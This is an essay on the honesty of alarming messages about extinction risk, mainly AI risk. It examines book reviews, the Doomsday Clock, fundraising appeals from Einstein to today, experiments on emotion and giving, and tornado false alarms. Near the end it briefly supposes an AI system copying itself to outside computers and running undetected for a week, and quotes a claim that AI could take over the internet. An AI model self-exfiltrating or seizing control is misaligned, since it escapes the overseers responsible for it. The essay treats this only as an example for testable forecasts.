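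*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a sympathetic review, identifies a more specific omission. It argues that researchers may have far more experience of controlling AI by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that the book has almost nothing on why this wouldn't help. The book's authors may have a good answer, but readers can't weigh the objection if they never see it. This matters most for people new to the subject, whose estimates rose the most when Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard.

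The best excuse for the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is lack of space. *IABIED and Memetic Engineering* argues that anyone who wants to coordinate millions of people gets about five words. The title already has six, and "probably" would make seven. Yudkowsky and Soares had no duty to add it, because they don't think it is needed. An author who thought the chance of everyone dying was 50% could not defend the same title on those grounds.

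In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that the book's authors don't represent the scientific consensus, and that one of them, Yudkowsky, once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he adds that a person can be overconfident and a "serial doom-monger" and still be right. This is fair, because the failed prediction is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it has no bearing on whether his present argument is sound.

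### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced in 1947, represents the danger of global catastrophe as a number of minutes or seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest setting ever and cited reasons including the arms race, rising temperatures and possible attacks with engineered diseases.

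The Doomsday Clock's "eighty-five seconds" is not a measurement, though it looks like one. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* recounts that the artist Martyl Langsdorf put the hand at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 because "it looked good to my eye". Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in an interview that Lifehacker quotes. The time left on the Clock is now about a fifth of what it was in 1947, but nobody claims that the world is therefore five times as dangerous.

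The Bulletin's staff are open about this. In answers to common questions, which Transcend reprinted, they say the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compare their work to a doctor's diagnosis, although a doctor has seen other patients with the same illness and they have no comparable cases.

The image also implies things that the written statement doesn't. Ordinary clocks only run forward, so a viewer may feel that midnight has to come, although the Bulletin has often moved the hand back. The settings also invite comparison between years. Boisvert, in *Fear and Time*, points out that the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 2015 but at seven during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when nuclear war seemed days away. A defender could reply that the Clock follows slow trends and that the crisis was over in two weeks. Following slow trends is reasonable, but a viewer who hears "the closest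 it has ever been" can't know that the scale leaves out the most dangerous two weeks of the Cold War.

Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the Bulletin's founders, wanted to save civilisation by "scaring men into rationality", according to Salon (2023). The Doomsday Clock probably does little harm as a symbol, since most adults realise it is not a real countdown. It misleads when a news report gives the seconds to midnight but leaves out the Bulletin's reasons and its requests, some of which are specific and sensible, such as talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their arsenals.

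### A worst case with two million readers

In July 2017, New York Magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a cover story by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about what climate change might do by the end of the century. It described deadly heat waves, failed harvests, plagues and wars over resources. Within about a week, people had read it more than two million times.

In Common Dreams, the psychologist Margaret Klein Salamon, who founded The Climate Mobilization, described the argument that followed. Critics found factual errors. The climate scientist Michael Mann, writing with Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles, objected that "fear does not motivate" and often makes people disengage. The meteorologist Eric Holthaus worried that an article "not suitably grounded in fact" could cause needless panic, and reported that readers were losing sleep and reconsidering having children.

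The errors are a matter of honesty, and the magazine should have corrected them whether or not they frightened anyone. Mann's objection, by contrast, is about whether the message works, and the health and climate experiments show that his objection is too strong. Even if he were right, that would be a reason to choose a different message, not evidence that this one was dishonest.

Salamon defended the article as largely accurate about the worst cases and wrote, "Our job is not to protect people from the truth". She also saw the lost sleep as a good sign, because it meant people were starting to face the emergency.

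Her defence misses the main problem, which is that a worst case is only one possibility, and readers need to know roughly how likely it is. Wallace-Wells was open to criticism if readers finished the article thinking he had described the most likely future. Scientists who describe only the middle of the range can mislead people too, because a small chance of disaster may be the best reason to act. A fair article would cover both the likely outcomes and the worst case, though it would probably have fewer readers.

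### Schneider on being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of this problem in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. Critics have quoted part of it against him ever since. In 1996, after the economist Julian Simon misquoted the remark in an American Physical Society newsletter, Schneider printed the whole of it there.

Schneider said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he argued that scientists also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest,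 and he added, "I hope that means being both."

Simon quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", words Schneider never used, and later told the editor that the quotation was false. Schneider complained that other critics usually cut the last line of his actual statement. He explained that he had been objecting to soundbites, because nobody on television gets enough time to cover all the caveats or all the plausible dangers.

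Schneider's critics were unfair, but his full remark isn't entirely reassuring. A scientist who makes "little mention" of her doubts is likely to sound surer than she is. And if she can be both effective and honest, it's not clear what she has to balance. Schneider was probably thinking aloud about a real temptation and hoping that he and his colleagues would resist it.

His later advice is more useful. He wanted scientists to separate what can happen and how likely it is, which are scientific questions, from what to do about it, which depends on people's values. He also wanted them to say which of their probabilities are subjective. For short interviews, he recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. A speaker who believes the risk is 10% might compare it to Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver, and add that nobody is sure how many chambers hold bullets.

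Schneider also suggested publishing at several lengths, from editorials to whole books, so that curious people could find the caveats. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with a title, a book and an online supplement. But far more people see the title than reach the supplement, where the authors explain that they aren't completely certain.

### The case for exaggerating

Some people would defend exaggerating the risk. Audiences discount what campaigners tell them, so a speaker who wants people to believe in a 10% risk may have to say 20%. Companies that profit from AI have reasons to play down the danger. The stakes also seem to outweigh the ordinary duty to be truthful. If an exaggeration lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and few people would refuse to lie to save that many.

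Exaggerating a risk because listeners discount what they hear is self-defeating. If listeners halve every figure, a speaker who believes the risk is 10% can say 20% to convey it. But once listeners notice that campaigners double their figures, they will divide by four, and she will have to say 40%. Anyone who honestly says 10% will then leave them with 2.5%. Each exaggeration makes it harder for truthful colleagues to convey what they think, and it may also damage trust if a predicted disaster doesn't come.

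The argument from 8,000 lives assumes that the speaker knows whether her lie will help or harm, but she is very unsure of her own 10% estimate. If the real figure is far lower, her exaggeration could help pass a law that blocks useful medicines and saves nobody. If she had told other people what she thought and why, they could have corrected her mistake. Honesty arguably matters more for extinction than for most dangers, because there are no death rates to consult. Most of the public's evidence consists of sincere estimates and the reasons behind them, and a campaigner who inflates her estimate corrupts that evidence.

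This doesn't show that exaggerating is always wrong. If a campaigner knew that one false sentence would stop a launch that was certain to kill everyone, she should say it, but campaigners are never in that position.

### Thirty minutes of second-hand smoke

Anti-smoking groups have exaggerated risks for a good cause. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he criticised these groups. His 2007 paper, *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, examined claims about what brief exposure to smoke does to a healthy person.

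In 2006 the group Action on Smoking and Health announced that breathing secondhand smoke for 30 minutes could raise a non-smoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. It cited the Centers for Disease Control and used the claim to argue for smoking bans on beaches and in parks. But the Centers' researchers had written that 30 minutes of exposure changed the function of the artery lining about as much in non-smokers as in smokers.

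That statement came from a Japanese experiment in which smoke did disturb the lining of the arteries. If this happens repeatedly for years, it can lead to heart disease, but campaigners presented this early step in a slow disease as a cause of sudden death. Arteries don't clog in half an hour, and a single fatty meal also disturbs their lining for up to four hours. In the same experiment, the smoke had no effect on the ordinary flow of blood to the heart.

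Other groups made similar claims. SmokeFreeOhio warned of a higher risk of heart attack after 20 minutes of exposure to smoke. A South African foundation said half an hour of smoke raised the risk of heart disease by 30%, which is roughly the figure for long-term exposure. Siegel accepted that brief exposure might trigger a heart attack in someone who already had severe heart disease, and he wouldn't have objected to a warning limited to such people.

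The exaggeration was unnecessary. Siegel cites an official estimate that long-term exposure to second-hand smoke kills between 23,000 and 70,000 Americans a year through heart disease. That is a strong argument for banning smoking in bars, where staff breathe the smoke every working day, but a weak one for banning it on a beach.

Siegel argued that even if false claims did more good than harm by helping to pass smoking bans, they would still violate people's right to accurate information about their health. He also warned that the movement could lose its credibility because of them, though he had no data showing that this had happened. His colleagues accused him of taking tobacco money and removed him from an email list, and he says that none of them answered his scientific arguments.

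Nobody can check an inflated estimate of extinction risk the way Siegel could check the claim, by opening the original study and showing that the two didn't match. Often only the person who gives a figure knows that it is too high, so organisations that warn of extinction need colleagues who will ask where a number came from, and need to keep them on the email list.

### Understating the danger to seem respectable

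A speaker can also mislead people by sounding calmer than she is. Suppose the woman who puts the chance of extinction at 10% tells a parliamentary committee that AI "raises some long-term safety questions". The statement is true, but nobody on the committee would guess that she thinks its members have at least a one in ten chance of being killed within a decade.

Some people do seem to hold back their concerns in public. HOLO described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Soares, announcing his book in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, hoped that people would stop discussing the danger "in hushed tones". Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans have a long history of "not wanting to sound alarmist".

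History doesn't settle who is right. Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. Shariatmadari answers with Malthus's predictions about population and the Y2K computer bug. Examples are easy to find for either side, so to learn whether experts who play down dangers are wrong more often than those who raise the alarm, someone would have to count all the warnings, including the forgotten ones.

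*Book Review*, Astral Codex Ten's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that moderates and the authors' institute each believe their own message and also think it works best. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with industry and government, while the institute thinks bluntness works because the public is tired of careful phrasing. Both could be sincere, but the coincidence is convenient. Campaigners can check themselves by asking whether they would still describe the danger the same way if a poll showed that the other style won more support.

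Understatement is often easier to defend than exaggeration, because nobody has to mention everything they believe. A lobbyist working on a bill about chatbots and children can leave extinction out of the meeting unless a legislator asks whether she thinks AI might kill everyone. If she believes the chance is 10% and calls the idea science fiction, she is lying just as much as the speaker who says it will certainly happen.

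## Using fear to ask donors for money

Less than a year after Hiroshima, scientists were asking the American public for money to prevent a nuclear war. On 24 May 1946, Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans asking for $200,000, according to a New York Times report that appears in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*. He wrote as chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for groups that taught people about the bomb.

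### Einstein's appeals

Einstein told the recipients that the atom had changed everything "save our modes of thinking", and that the world was drifting towards catastrophe. He also said that mankind's destiny "is being decided today now at this moment" (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). This was dramatic but had some basis, because three weeks later the United States presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy.

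The first appeal raised nearly $100,000, worth more than $1.5 million today. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that in November the committee began a campaign for $1,000,000 to publicise six statements about atomic energy. In a letter of 22 January 1947, Einstein (1947) compared the release of atomic energy to the discovery of fire and warned that "there is no secret and there is no defense". He called public understanding "our only security and our only hope", then asked for the million dollars without describing a burning city or any victims.

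The claim that there was no secret held up well. In *One World or None*, a book the scientists published in 1946, two physicists guessed that an industrialised country such as the Soviet Union could build a bomb in about six years, but the Soviet Union did it in three.

The six statements are harder to defend, because the committee said that all atomic scientists accepted them. Drueding points out that only the first three were technical: bombs would become cheap and more destructive, there was no defence, and other countries could learn to make them. The rest were political judgements or forecasts outside physicists' expertise, including that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order and that only international control and an end to war could solve the problem. The claim of unanimity was also an exaggeration, since the physicist Edward Teller publicly argued that scientists should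 keep the country prepared for war if international control proved impossible.

The committee's appeals were still urgent in 1947. That August, Einstein sent the artist Alice Archer Sewall James a statement titled "The Last Hour Before Midnight" with his *Letter from Albert Einstein for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (1947). In the letter, which was calmer, he asked Americans to understand why the Russians distrusted foreigners. James promised money and recommended several books to Einstein.

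Donors sent the committee between $1 and $10,000, often with letters expressing deep fear, according to Oregon State University, which holds thousands of the letters. The appeals may not have caused this fear, since Hiroshima had already frightened people. Drueding found that more people wrote in response to articles and broadcasts than to the committee's own mailings. Einstein's fame must also have helped raise money. But some of the committee's material did hold people's attention. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) recalls finding the committee's 1946 statement among the papers of his father, a "largely apolitical" businessman who had underlined parts of it.

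By May 1948 the committee had at least 15,000 American supporters, and the next month it stopped asking for money. Its members still agreed about the danger but no longer about the remedy. Some wanted a world government, others wanted patience with the United Nations, and only eight of the twelve had signed the latest statement. Harold Oram, who ran the fundraising, wrote that the disagreement "sadly curtails the possibility of effective fund raising". His reason was partly practical but also scrupulous, since people were still afraid and a less careful fundraiser would have sent them another letter.

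### Did the scientists' campaign fail?

The journalist Wendy Melillo thinks the scientists used fear badly. Her *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (2023) describes a related campaign that the Federation of American Scientists ran with help from the advertising industry. From late summer 1946, announcers read warnings on popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's. In one warning, listeners heard that their ignorance was "a keg of dynamite" and that they were sitting on it.

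Melillo argues that this approach backfired because the scientists couldn't afford a pamphlet to go with the broadcasts and never explained what ordinary people could do to bring about international control. In October 1945, only 17% of Americans wanted the United Nations to control the making of atomic bombs, but Melillo cites no later poll in which the figure fell. Her evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the campaign may have had no effect.

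Some of the scientists' other material did tell people what to do. A leaflet called *Education for Survival*, which had sold 30,000 copies by June 1946, asked readers to write to their congressmen. According to Drueding, the scientists also used short appeals to seek support for the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control. The act became law that August. Congress could pass it alone, but international control needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which letters from American voters could not secure.

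The scientists' financial arrangements made things worse. The Emergency Committee was tax-exempt, so it could pay for education but not for lobbying. The Federation did lobby, and by September 1946 it owed $10,000. Frightened donors were therefore giving to the group that couldn't ask Congress for a particular law, and some of them may not have realised this.

Einstein didn't think fear was bad in itself. In November 1945 he told The Atlantic that the threat of atomic weapons might push humanity to put its affairs in order, which "without the pressure of fear, it would not do". In *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, the historian Lawrence Wittner accepts that Einstein's early hopes came to nothing. But he says the manifesto Einstein signed with Bertrand Russell in 1955 helped set off the protests that led to the first significant controls on nuclear arms.

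Boyer also credits fear with a "crucial role" in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. By then people knew that strontium 90 from the tests was reaching mothers' milk and babies' teeth. The danger was specific, and three governments could largely remove it by testing underground. The case fits the experimental evidence on efficacy. However, neither historian can show how much fear contributed, and Boyer was an occasional anti-nuclear activist.

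### What experiments have found about emotion and giving

Most fundraising techniques have a small effect. Across 21 systematic reviews covering more than two million people, the average correlation between using a technique and receiving more or larger donations is 0.08. That is equivalent to an effect size of about 0.16, roughly half the average for fear appeals in health.

The fundraising techniques with the best evidence are focusing on one beneficiary, making donations visible to others, describing what a donation achieves and making it tax-deductible. An organisation that works against extinction can't easily use the first, because it can't point to a particular person it has saved. People also give more when a problem is severe and certain. Extinction is as severe as a problem can be, but it isn't certain, so fundraisers have a reason to make it sound more certain than it is. Merely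 rewording an appeal to say that a gift prevents a loss makes no measurable difference.

Guilt appeals had a modest average effect of 0.19 across the 26 studies in *When guilt works*, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.28. But the average covers seven kinds of outcome, including whether the message made people feel guilty at all, so fundraisers can't use it to predict donations.

The most relevant laboratory experiment compared guilt with hope and anxiety. Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues, in *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?*, showed 301 students one of four short videos. One was neutral, and the others were about the chances of limiting climate change, its consequences, or how humans cause it. The students could then give away some of the money they had received for taking part, to tree-planting projects either nearby or far away. The results, compared with the neutral video,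 were:

| Video meant to arouse | Chance of giving | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | No clear change | Lower |
| Anxiety | No clear change | Lower |
| Guilt | Higher | No clear change |

Bechtoldt and colleagues expected anxiety to make more people donate, but in smaller amounts, because they would doubt that anything could help. Anxiety did reduce the amounts, but it didn't increase the number of donors. The explanation for the smaller amounts is doubtful, since the hopeful video also reduced them. With about 75 students in each group, some of this could be due to chance. The students who donated also felt less guilty afterwards, which suggests that some gave to feel better. That isn't necessarily bad for the charity, but people who feel better may not donate again.

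Even fewer studies test fear directly. Bechtoldt and colleagues cite one by Palosaari's team, who frightened people and found no significant difference in what they gave to fight climate change. In another, Ibanez and colleagues tried to induce fear and failed, although awe did increase donations. Sadness, which charities often use in their advertising, raised donations in one environmental experiment and lowered them in another. The most encouraging result for fear still comes from the large American climate study, in which a message that combined fear, injustice and efficacy raised financial action by five percentage points.

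None of these experiments concerned extinction. Climate donors can picture what their money buys, such as a tree, whereas donors to an AI campaign are often paying for meetings. The effect could therefore be smaller for extinction, or it could be larger because donors think their own lives are at stake. Nobody knows which, but a charity with a large mailing list could find out quite cheaply by randomly assigning donors to receive different letters and publishing the results.

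The type of organisation may also matter. *Does Sadness Sell?* (2025) reports that people judged for-profit fundraisers less favourably when they used sad stories instead of plain facts. If fear works the same way, the public would respond less favourably to an AI company that asked for money by describing the end of the world than to a charity that did the same, and that reaction would be reasonable.

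### How current appeals are worded

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which the scientists' movement founded in 1945, still raises money by warning of catastrophe. Its advertisement reads "Our future is at stake", followed by "You can help create solutions by supporting our nonprofit mission to reduce existential threats." The pictures behind the text include surveillance cameras and biosecurity researchers as well as fires and missiles.

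The advertisement describes the threat vividly, but "help create solutions" could mean almost anything. Einstein at least named a sum and said it would pay for public education. An advertisement has less room than a letter, but the Bulletin's staff could have written "help us publish", which is shorter and more accurate.

Other organisations separate the warning from the request for money. ControlAI's front page is the most frightening, but it asks readers to contact a politician. The Center for AI Safety and PauseAI UK ask for money in much calmer terms. Three organisations are too few to establish a pattern.

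### A few very rich donors

Most of the money for work on AI risk seems to come from a handful of people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of what she calls AI doom, has traced much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Fortune (2025) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion.

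That total includes money for studying the risk as well as for trying to reduce it, so much of it will have paid for research that did not frighten anyone. Even so, ten million people would have to give $100 each to match it. The Emergency Committee had 15,000 supporters and depended on the public far more than these groups do.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. This doesn't follow from the figures, because rich people can pay for a campaign about something that already worries the public, as they do in most elections. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* cites an April 2023 poll in which 46% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race. Funded campaigns may have contributed to that number, but ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and even the film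 *The Day After* barely changed how much Americans worried about nuclear war.

If a few donors supply most of the money, frightening public messages probably aren't mainly for raising funds. Campaigners want voters to put pressure on politicians, and a group can spend a billionaire's grant on alarming people who will never donate to it. The common suspicion that charities scare the public for its money then no longer applies, but people may suspect instead that a few rich donors are paying to change what everyone else fears. An organisation can partly answer that suspicion by naming its funders alongside its warning.

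Small donors may still matter to these groups. A campaign with 10,000 of them can tell a legislator that it has real supporters, and it can survive if one billionaire donor loses interest. An honest fundraiser could give those reasons, though they are less stirring than an appeal to save the world.

### What a $100 gift does

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year and this reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. That is one life for every $1,250, so a $100 gift saves an average of 0.08 lives. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes need several thousand dollars to save a life, so the gift looks more cost-effective than a donation to those programmes.

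But if every dollar contributes equally, the chance that the $100 prevents extinction is one in a hundred billion. In every other case it saves nobody from extinction. The same is very nearly true of the whole $10 million, which makes no difference 999,999 times out of a million. A fundraiser could describe the gift in several ways:

| What the fundraiser writes | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| "Your $100 will save lives." | No. It almost certainly won't. |
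| "Your $100 could save eight billion people." | It is true but misleading, because she leaves out the odds. |
| "Every $1,250 saves a life." | No. She makes an average sound like a routine result. |
| "We estimate one life per $1,250 on average, because of a tiny chance of saving everyone." | Yes, if she adds that the estimate is largely guesswork. |
| "Your $100 pays for two hours of research." | Yes, if it does, though the research may not help. |
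| "If 100,000 people give $100, we can pay for a year's work." | Yes, if she doesn't imply that a year's work will be enough. |

Fear makes the second claim worse than it looks. If frightened people neglect probability, as Sunstein argues, they will remember the eight billion people and forget the odds, even when the fundraiser prints them. Describing what a donation achieves is also one of the fundraising methods with better evidence behind it, so she will be tempted to claim more than she knows.

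A defender could say that most gifts to cancer research don't lead to a cure either, and nobody calls cancer charities dishonest for asking. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a tiny chance is never worth paying for. But cancer researchers can point to treatments that earlier donors helped fund, while nobody can point to an extinction that a charity prevented. The malaria estimate also rests on trials in which researchers counted deaths. If the $10 million really reduces the risk by one in a billion, saving a life costs $1.25 million, and no donor could tell the difference.

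The organisation might even do harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its work lowers the risk by two in a million, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 0.5 in a million, perhaps by provoking a careless race between countries. On average, the work still lowers the risk by one in a million, so "One life per $1,250" would be as accurate as before, but a donor would probably want to know about the 40% chance of harm.

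The example also assumes that the $100 adds to what the organisation spends. A large funder may be planning to cover whatever small donors don't, and then the $100 only leaves the funder with $100 more for something else. That could still do good, but it isn't what the donor intended. A charity in this position should tell donors, because they can't find out any other way.

An honest request might read, "Your gift almost certainly won't make the difference by itself. We think the work is worth paying for anyway, and here is why." This honesty may reduce donations less than a fundraiser would expect, if the finding from health research about messages that cast doubt on the recommended action also holds for donations.

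### False deadlines

American political campaigns often email supporters to say that a deadline expires at midnight, or that only an hour remains to have their gifts matched. Some deadlines are real, because campaigns have to report their finances on fixed dates. Campaigns make up others and announce a new one the next morning.

Existential-risk organisations can give donors a false deadline even when they sincerely believe in the danger. A campaigner may believe that humanity has until 2030 to stop superintelligent AI, but it doesn't follow that a supporter has until midnight to send $100, since the gift would do about as much good next week. The deadline is honest if something will happen at midnight, such as a vote, or if a funder will keep its money unless others give by then. If the funder would pay anyway, the offer to match is false. Matching offers may not work well either, because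 the increase in donations in experiments was too small to distinguish from chance.

Repeated urgent appeals also become harder to believe. In May 1946, Einstein's committee said that destiny was being decided "at this moment", and in June 1947 it said that it was the last hour before midnight. By the end of 1948, it had concluded that teaching people about atomic energy was a long-range task that nobody could finish on an emergency basis. The members hadn't been lying, and 1946 did offer a better chance than 1948. But a donor who had given everything she could spare in the first emergency would have had nothing left for the long-range task.

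### What fundraising codes require

Several professions have rules about this kind of pressure. Britain's Code of Fundraising Practice allows fundraisers to persuade people, but not to put undue pressure on them, keep asking unreasonably or exploit anyone in vulnerable circumstances. British advertisers also need a justifiable reason to cause fear or distress, must not cause too much, and can't use a shocking image merely to attract attention. American charities mostly follow voluntary codes, though state officials can act against appeals that deceive donors.

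Einstein's letters are clearly acceptable. The Bulletin's advertisement probably is too, since its pictures are no more disturbing than those on the evening news. A video of dying children followed by a donation form would need a stronger justification. Arguing that extinction would be worse isn't enough, because that argument would justify any image.

The rule against excessive fear is hard to apply to extinction. If someone complained about a poster reading "AI will kill your family", a regulator could rule that "will" is misleading. But to decide whether the fear was excessive, the regulator would have to know roughly how likely extinction is, and experts disagree about that. Regulators can more easily judge how a fundraiser behaves, for instance by counting phone calls and checking whether a deadline was real.

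Vulnerable donors are the hardest case. Suppose a man sends a charity his retirement savings of $40,000, with a letter saying that he hasn't slept since reading its website and expects AI to kill him by 2030. He may not be ill or confused, and if he were right about 2030, he would have little use for the money. But the charity's director puts the risk at 10%, so by her own estimate there is a 90% chance that AI won't kill him and that he will need his savings.

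She should tell him that and send most of the money back. He donated because of a belief that she thinks is wrong and that he probably got from her own website, so she has reason to return it even though some people would call that paternalistic, since adults may spend their savings as they like. If the charity saves one life per $1,250, returning $40,000 means 32 fewer lives saved on average, which will make her hesitate. But that figure depends on a guess about a one-in-a-million effect, and he will almost certainly need a pension.

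### Who advocates for future people answer to

Donors can stop giving, but they have little control over money they have already given. When the Emergency Committee dissolved in 1951, Einstein wanted to give its remaining money to the Quakers, because he thought the Bulletin had become a neutral publication and no longer served the committee's purpose. His colleagues gave it to the Bulletin. Either choice was defensible, but the thousands of people who had sent a few dollars to prevent a nuclear war presumably had no say.

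Organisations that work to prevent extinction often also claim to act for future generations, who have even less control. Bliss, a law professor, interviewed 53 people for a study of lawyers and other legal advocates in this field. One said that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Another called the movement the most inclusive of all because it tries to preserve everything.

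Including future people is convenient for their advocates, because people who don't exist yet can't dismiss them. Lawyers for young children have a similar freedom, but a judge can supervise them, and the children can complain when they grow up. Future people may never exist if their advocates do the job badly, and even if the advocates do it well, they will have died long before most of those people could thank them.

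Future people would presumably prefer to exist in a decent world, but it is much less obvious whether they would rather have a ban on superintelligent AI or a medical breakthrough that the ban would delay. An advocate who says "future generations demand a ban" is attributing her own opinion to people who can't contradict her.

The advocates Bliss studied are aware of some of these problems. They use formal methods to choose their goals and try to reduce their own cognitive biases, and Bliss counts uncertainty and supportive dissent among their community's norms. Bliss sees a tension between this approach and building a broader movement. The tension is clear in fundraising, where an organisation that has worked hard to keep bias out of its own decisions could then send donors a letter that relies on them ignoring how likely the risk is.

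In practice, such an organisation is accountable mostly to its funders. A donor who gives $5 million can ask for the reasoning behind the one-in-a-million estimate, while a donor who gives $100 usually gets a newsletter. A charity that relies on rich donors is less tempted to frighten small ones for money, but it can also carry on after losing the confidence of thousands of people. Publishing the estimate and the best arguments against it would give small donors something to check. The charity could also tell them in advance what would make it stop asking for money, such as a disagreement over the remedy like the one that ended Einstein's appeals.

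## How alarming messages affect public trust

An organisation that warns of extinction can lose the public's trust by seeming wrong or by seeming to gain from the alarm, even if it is honest. If it correctly says there is a 10% chance of disaster within ten years, there will probably be no disaster, and the warning may then look mistaken. If donations pay its staff, people can say that it needed the public to be afraid.

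### Nine times in ten, nothing happens

Suppose ten campaigners each warn of a different danger, and each correctly estimates a 10% chance of disaster this decade. On average, one disaster will happen. Over the next decade, people will accuse the other nine campaigners of raising false alarms, even though their estimates were correct.

When a flood or epidemic does happen, it reminds people why they should listen to warnings. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn the same lesson, so warnings of extinction will always look like false alarms to anyone able to judge them. A campaigner who correctly warns of a 10% risk of extinction in each of five decades has a 59% chance of seeming wrong all five times. Even if a ban on superintelligent AI prevented extinction, sceptics could say that there had been nothing to prevent.

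Surviving a decade should count against a warning of a 99% risk much more than against a warning of a 10% risk. Suppose a listener thinks the risk of extinction over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving in the first case and a 99.9% chance in the second, so after ten safe years the listener should still think there is a 47% chance that the higher figure was right. If the two figures were 99% and 0.1%, ten safe years should cut that chance from 50% to about 1%.

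A decade without disaster is a good reason to stop believing someone who was nearly certain of disaster, but not someone who put the chance at 10%. Few people will make this distinction, especially if the probability was in the small print. ControlAI's front page gives the date "before 2030", so its audience will soon be able to compare the warning with what happened.

### False alarms about tornadoes

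Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, and researchers have studied this most closely with tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed US data from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

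Later surveys cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that some people had stopped taking shelter. Simmons and Sutter hadn't tested this directly, because they counted casualties rather than how many people took shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in someone's county didn't predict whether they would take shelter, and, surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they are.

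People's statements about what they would do in a tornado are weaker evidence than the number of deaths in actual tornadoes. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the casualty study didn't account for. False alarms probably do some harm, but people evidently still listen to a service that is wrong three times out of four.

The tornado research suggests that one mistaken warning needn't ruin an organisation, as long as people have some other reason to trust it. Campaigners can't take much comfort from this, because their situation differs from that of forecasters. The weather service is right one time in four, and people see the wrecked houses on the news. Forecasters also don't ask for donations, as campaigners do. A family that shelters unnecessarily loses half an hour, while a country that bans a technology unnecessarily could lose a great deal, and its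 voters would have more reason to be angry.

### How a warner could earn trust

Stating a disaster's probability is the best-supported way to keep trust when the disaster may not happen. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using forecasts and advice that were sometimes false alarms. Slightly reducing false alarms had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

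Someone who hears "a 30% chance of ice" isn't surprised by a mild night. An organisation that prominently and repeatedly puts the chance of extinction at 10% is likewise protected from seeming wrong if extinction doesn't happen, unlike one that says "everyone dies". But people in the experiment saw dozens of forecasts and could learn what 30% meant in practice, which nobody can do with extinction.

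Campaigners could partly make up for this by predicting smaller events that people will still be around to check. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in a September 2026 essay that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Although this prediction has a date, it won't be proved wrong if the internet is fine in September 2027, because Amodei wrote only that the takeover "could" happen.

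A more useful prediction would be "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a week before anyone stops it." If a group published twenty predictions at 30%, about six should come true. If only one did, the public would have good reason to think the group exaggerates. A good record would be better evidence of a group's judgment than most campaigners can offer now. It wouldn't prove the group right about extinction, because someone who accurately predicts what hackers will do next year may still be a poor judge of whether machines will kill everyone.

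They could also correct themselves in public. An organisation that moves its predicted date from 2030 to 2035 could say so on the page that gave the old date, and explain why. Opponents would quote the correction for years, and it is unclear whether the public would reward the candour. Otherwise, the organisation leaves opponents to find the old date themselves, as reviewers did with Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology.

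### The week after Jacob Coxon resigned

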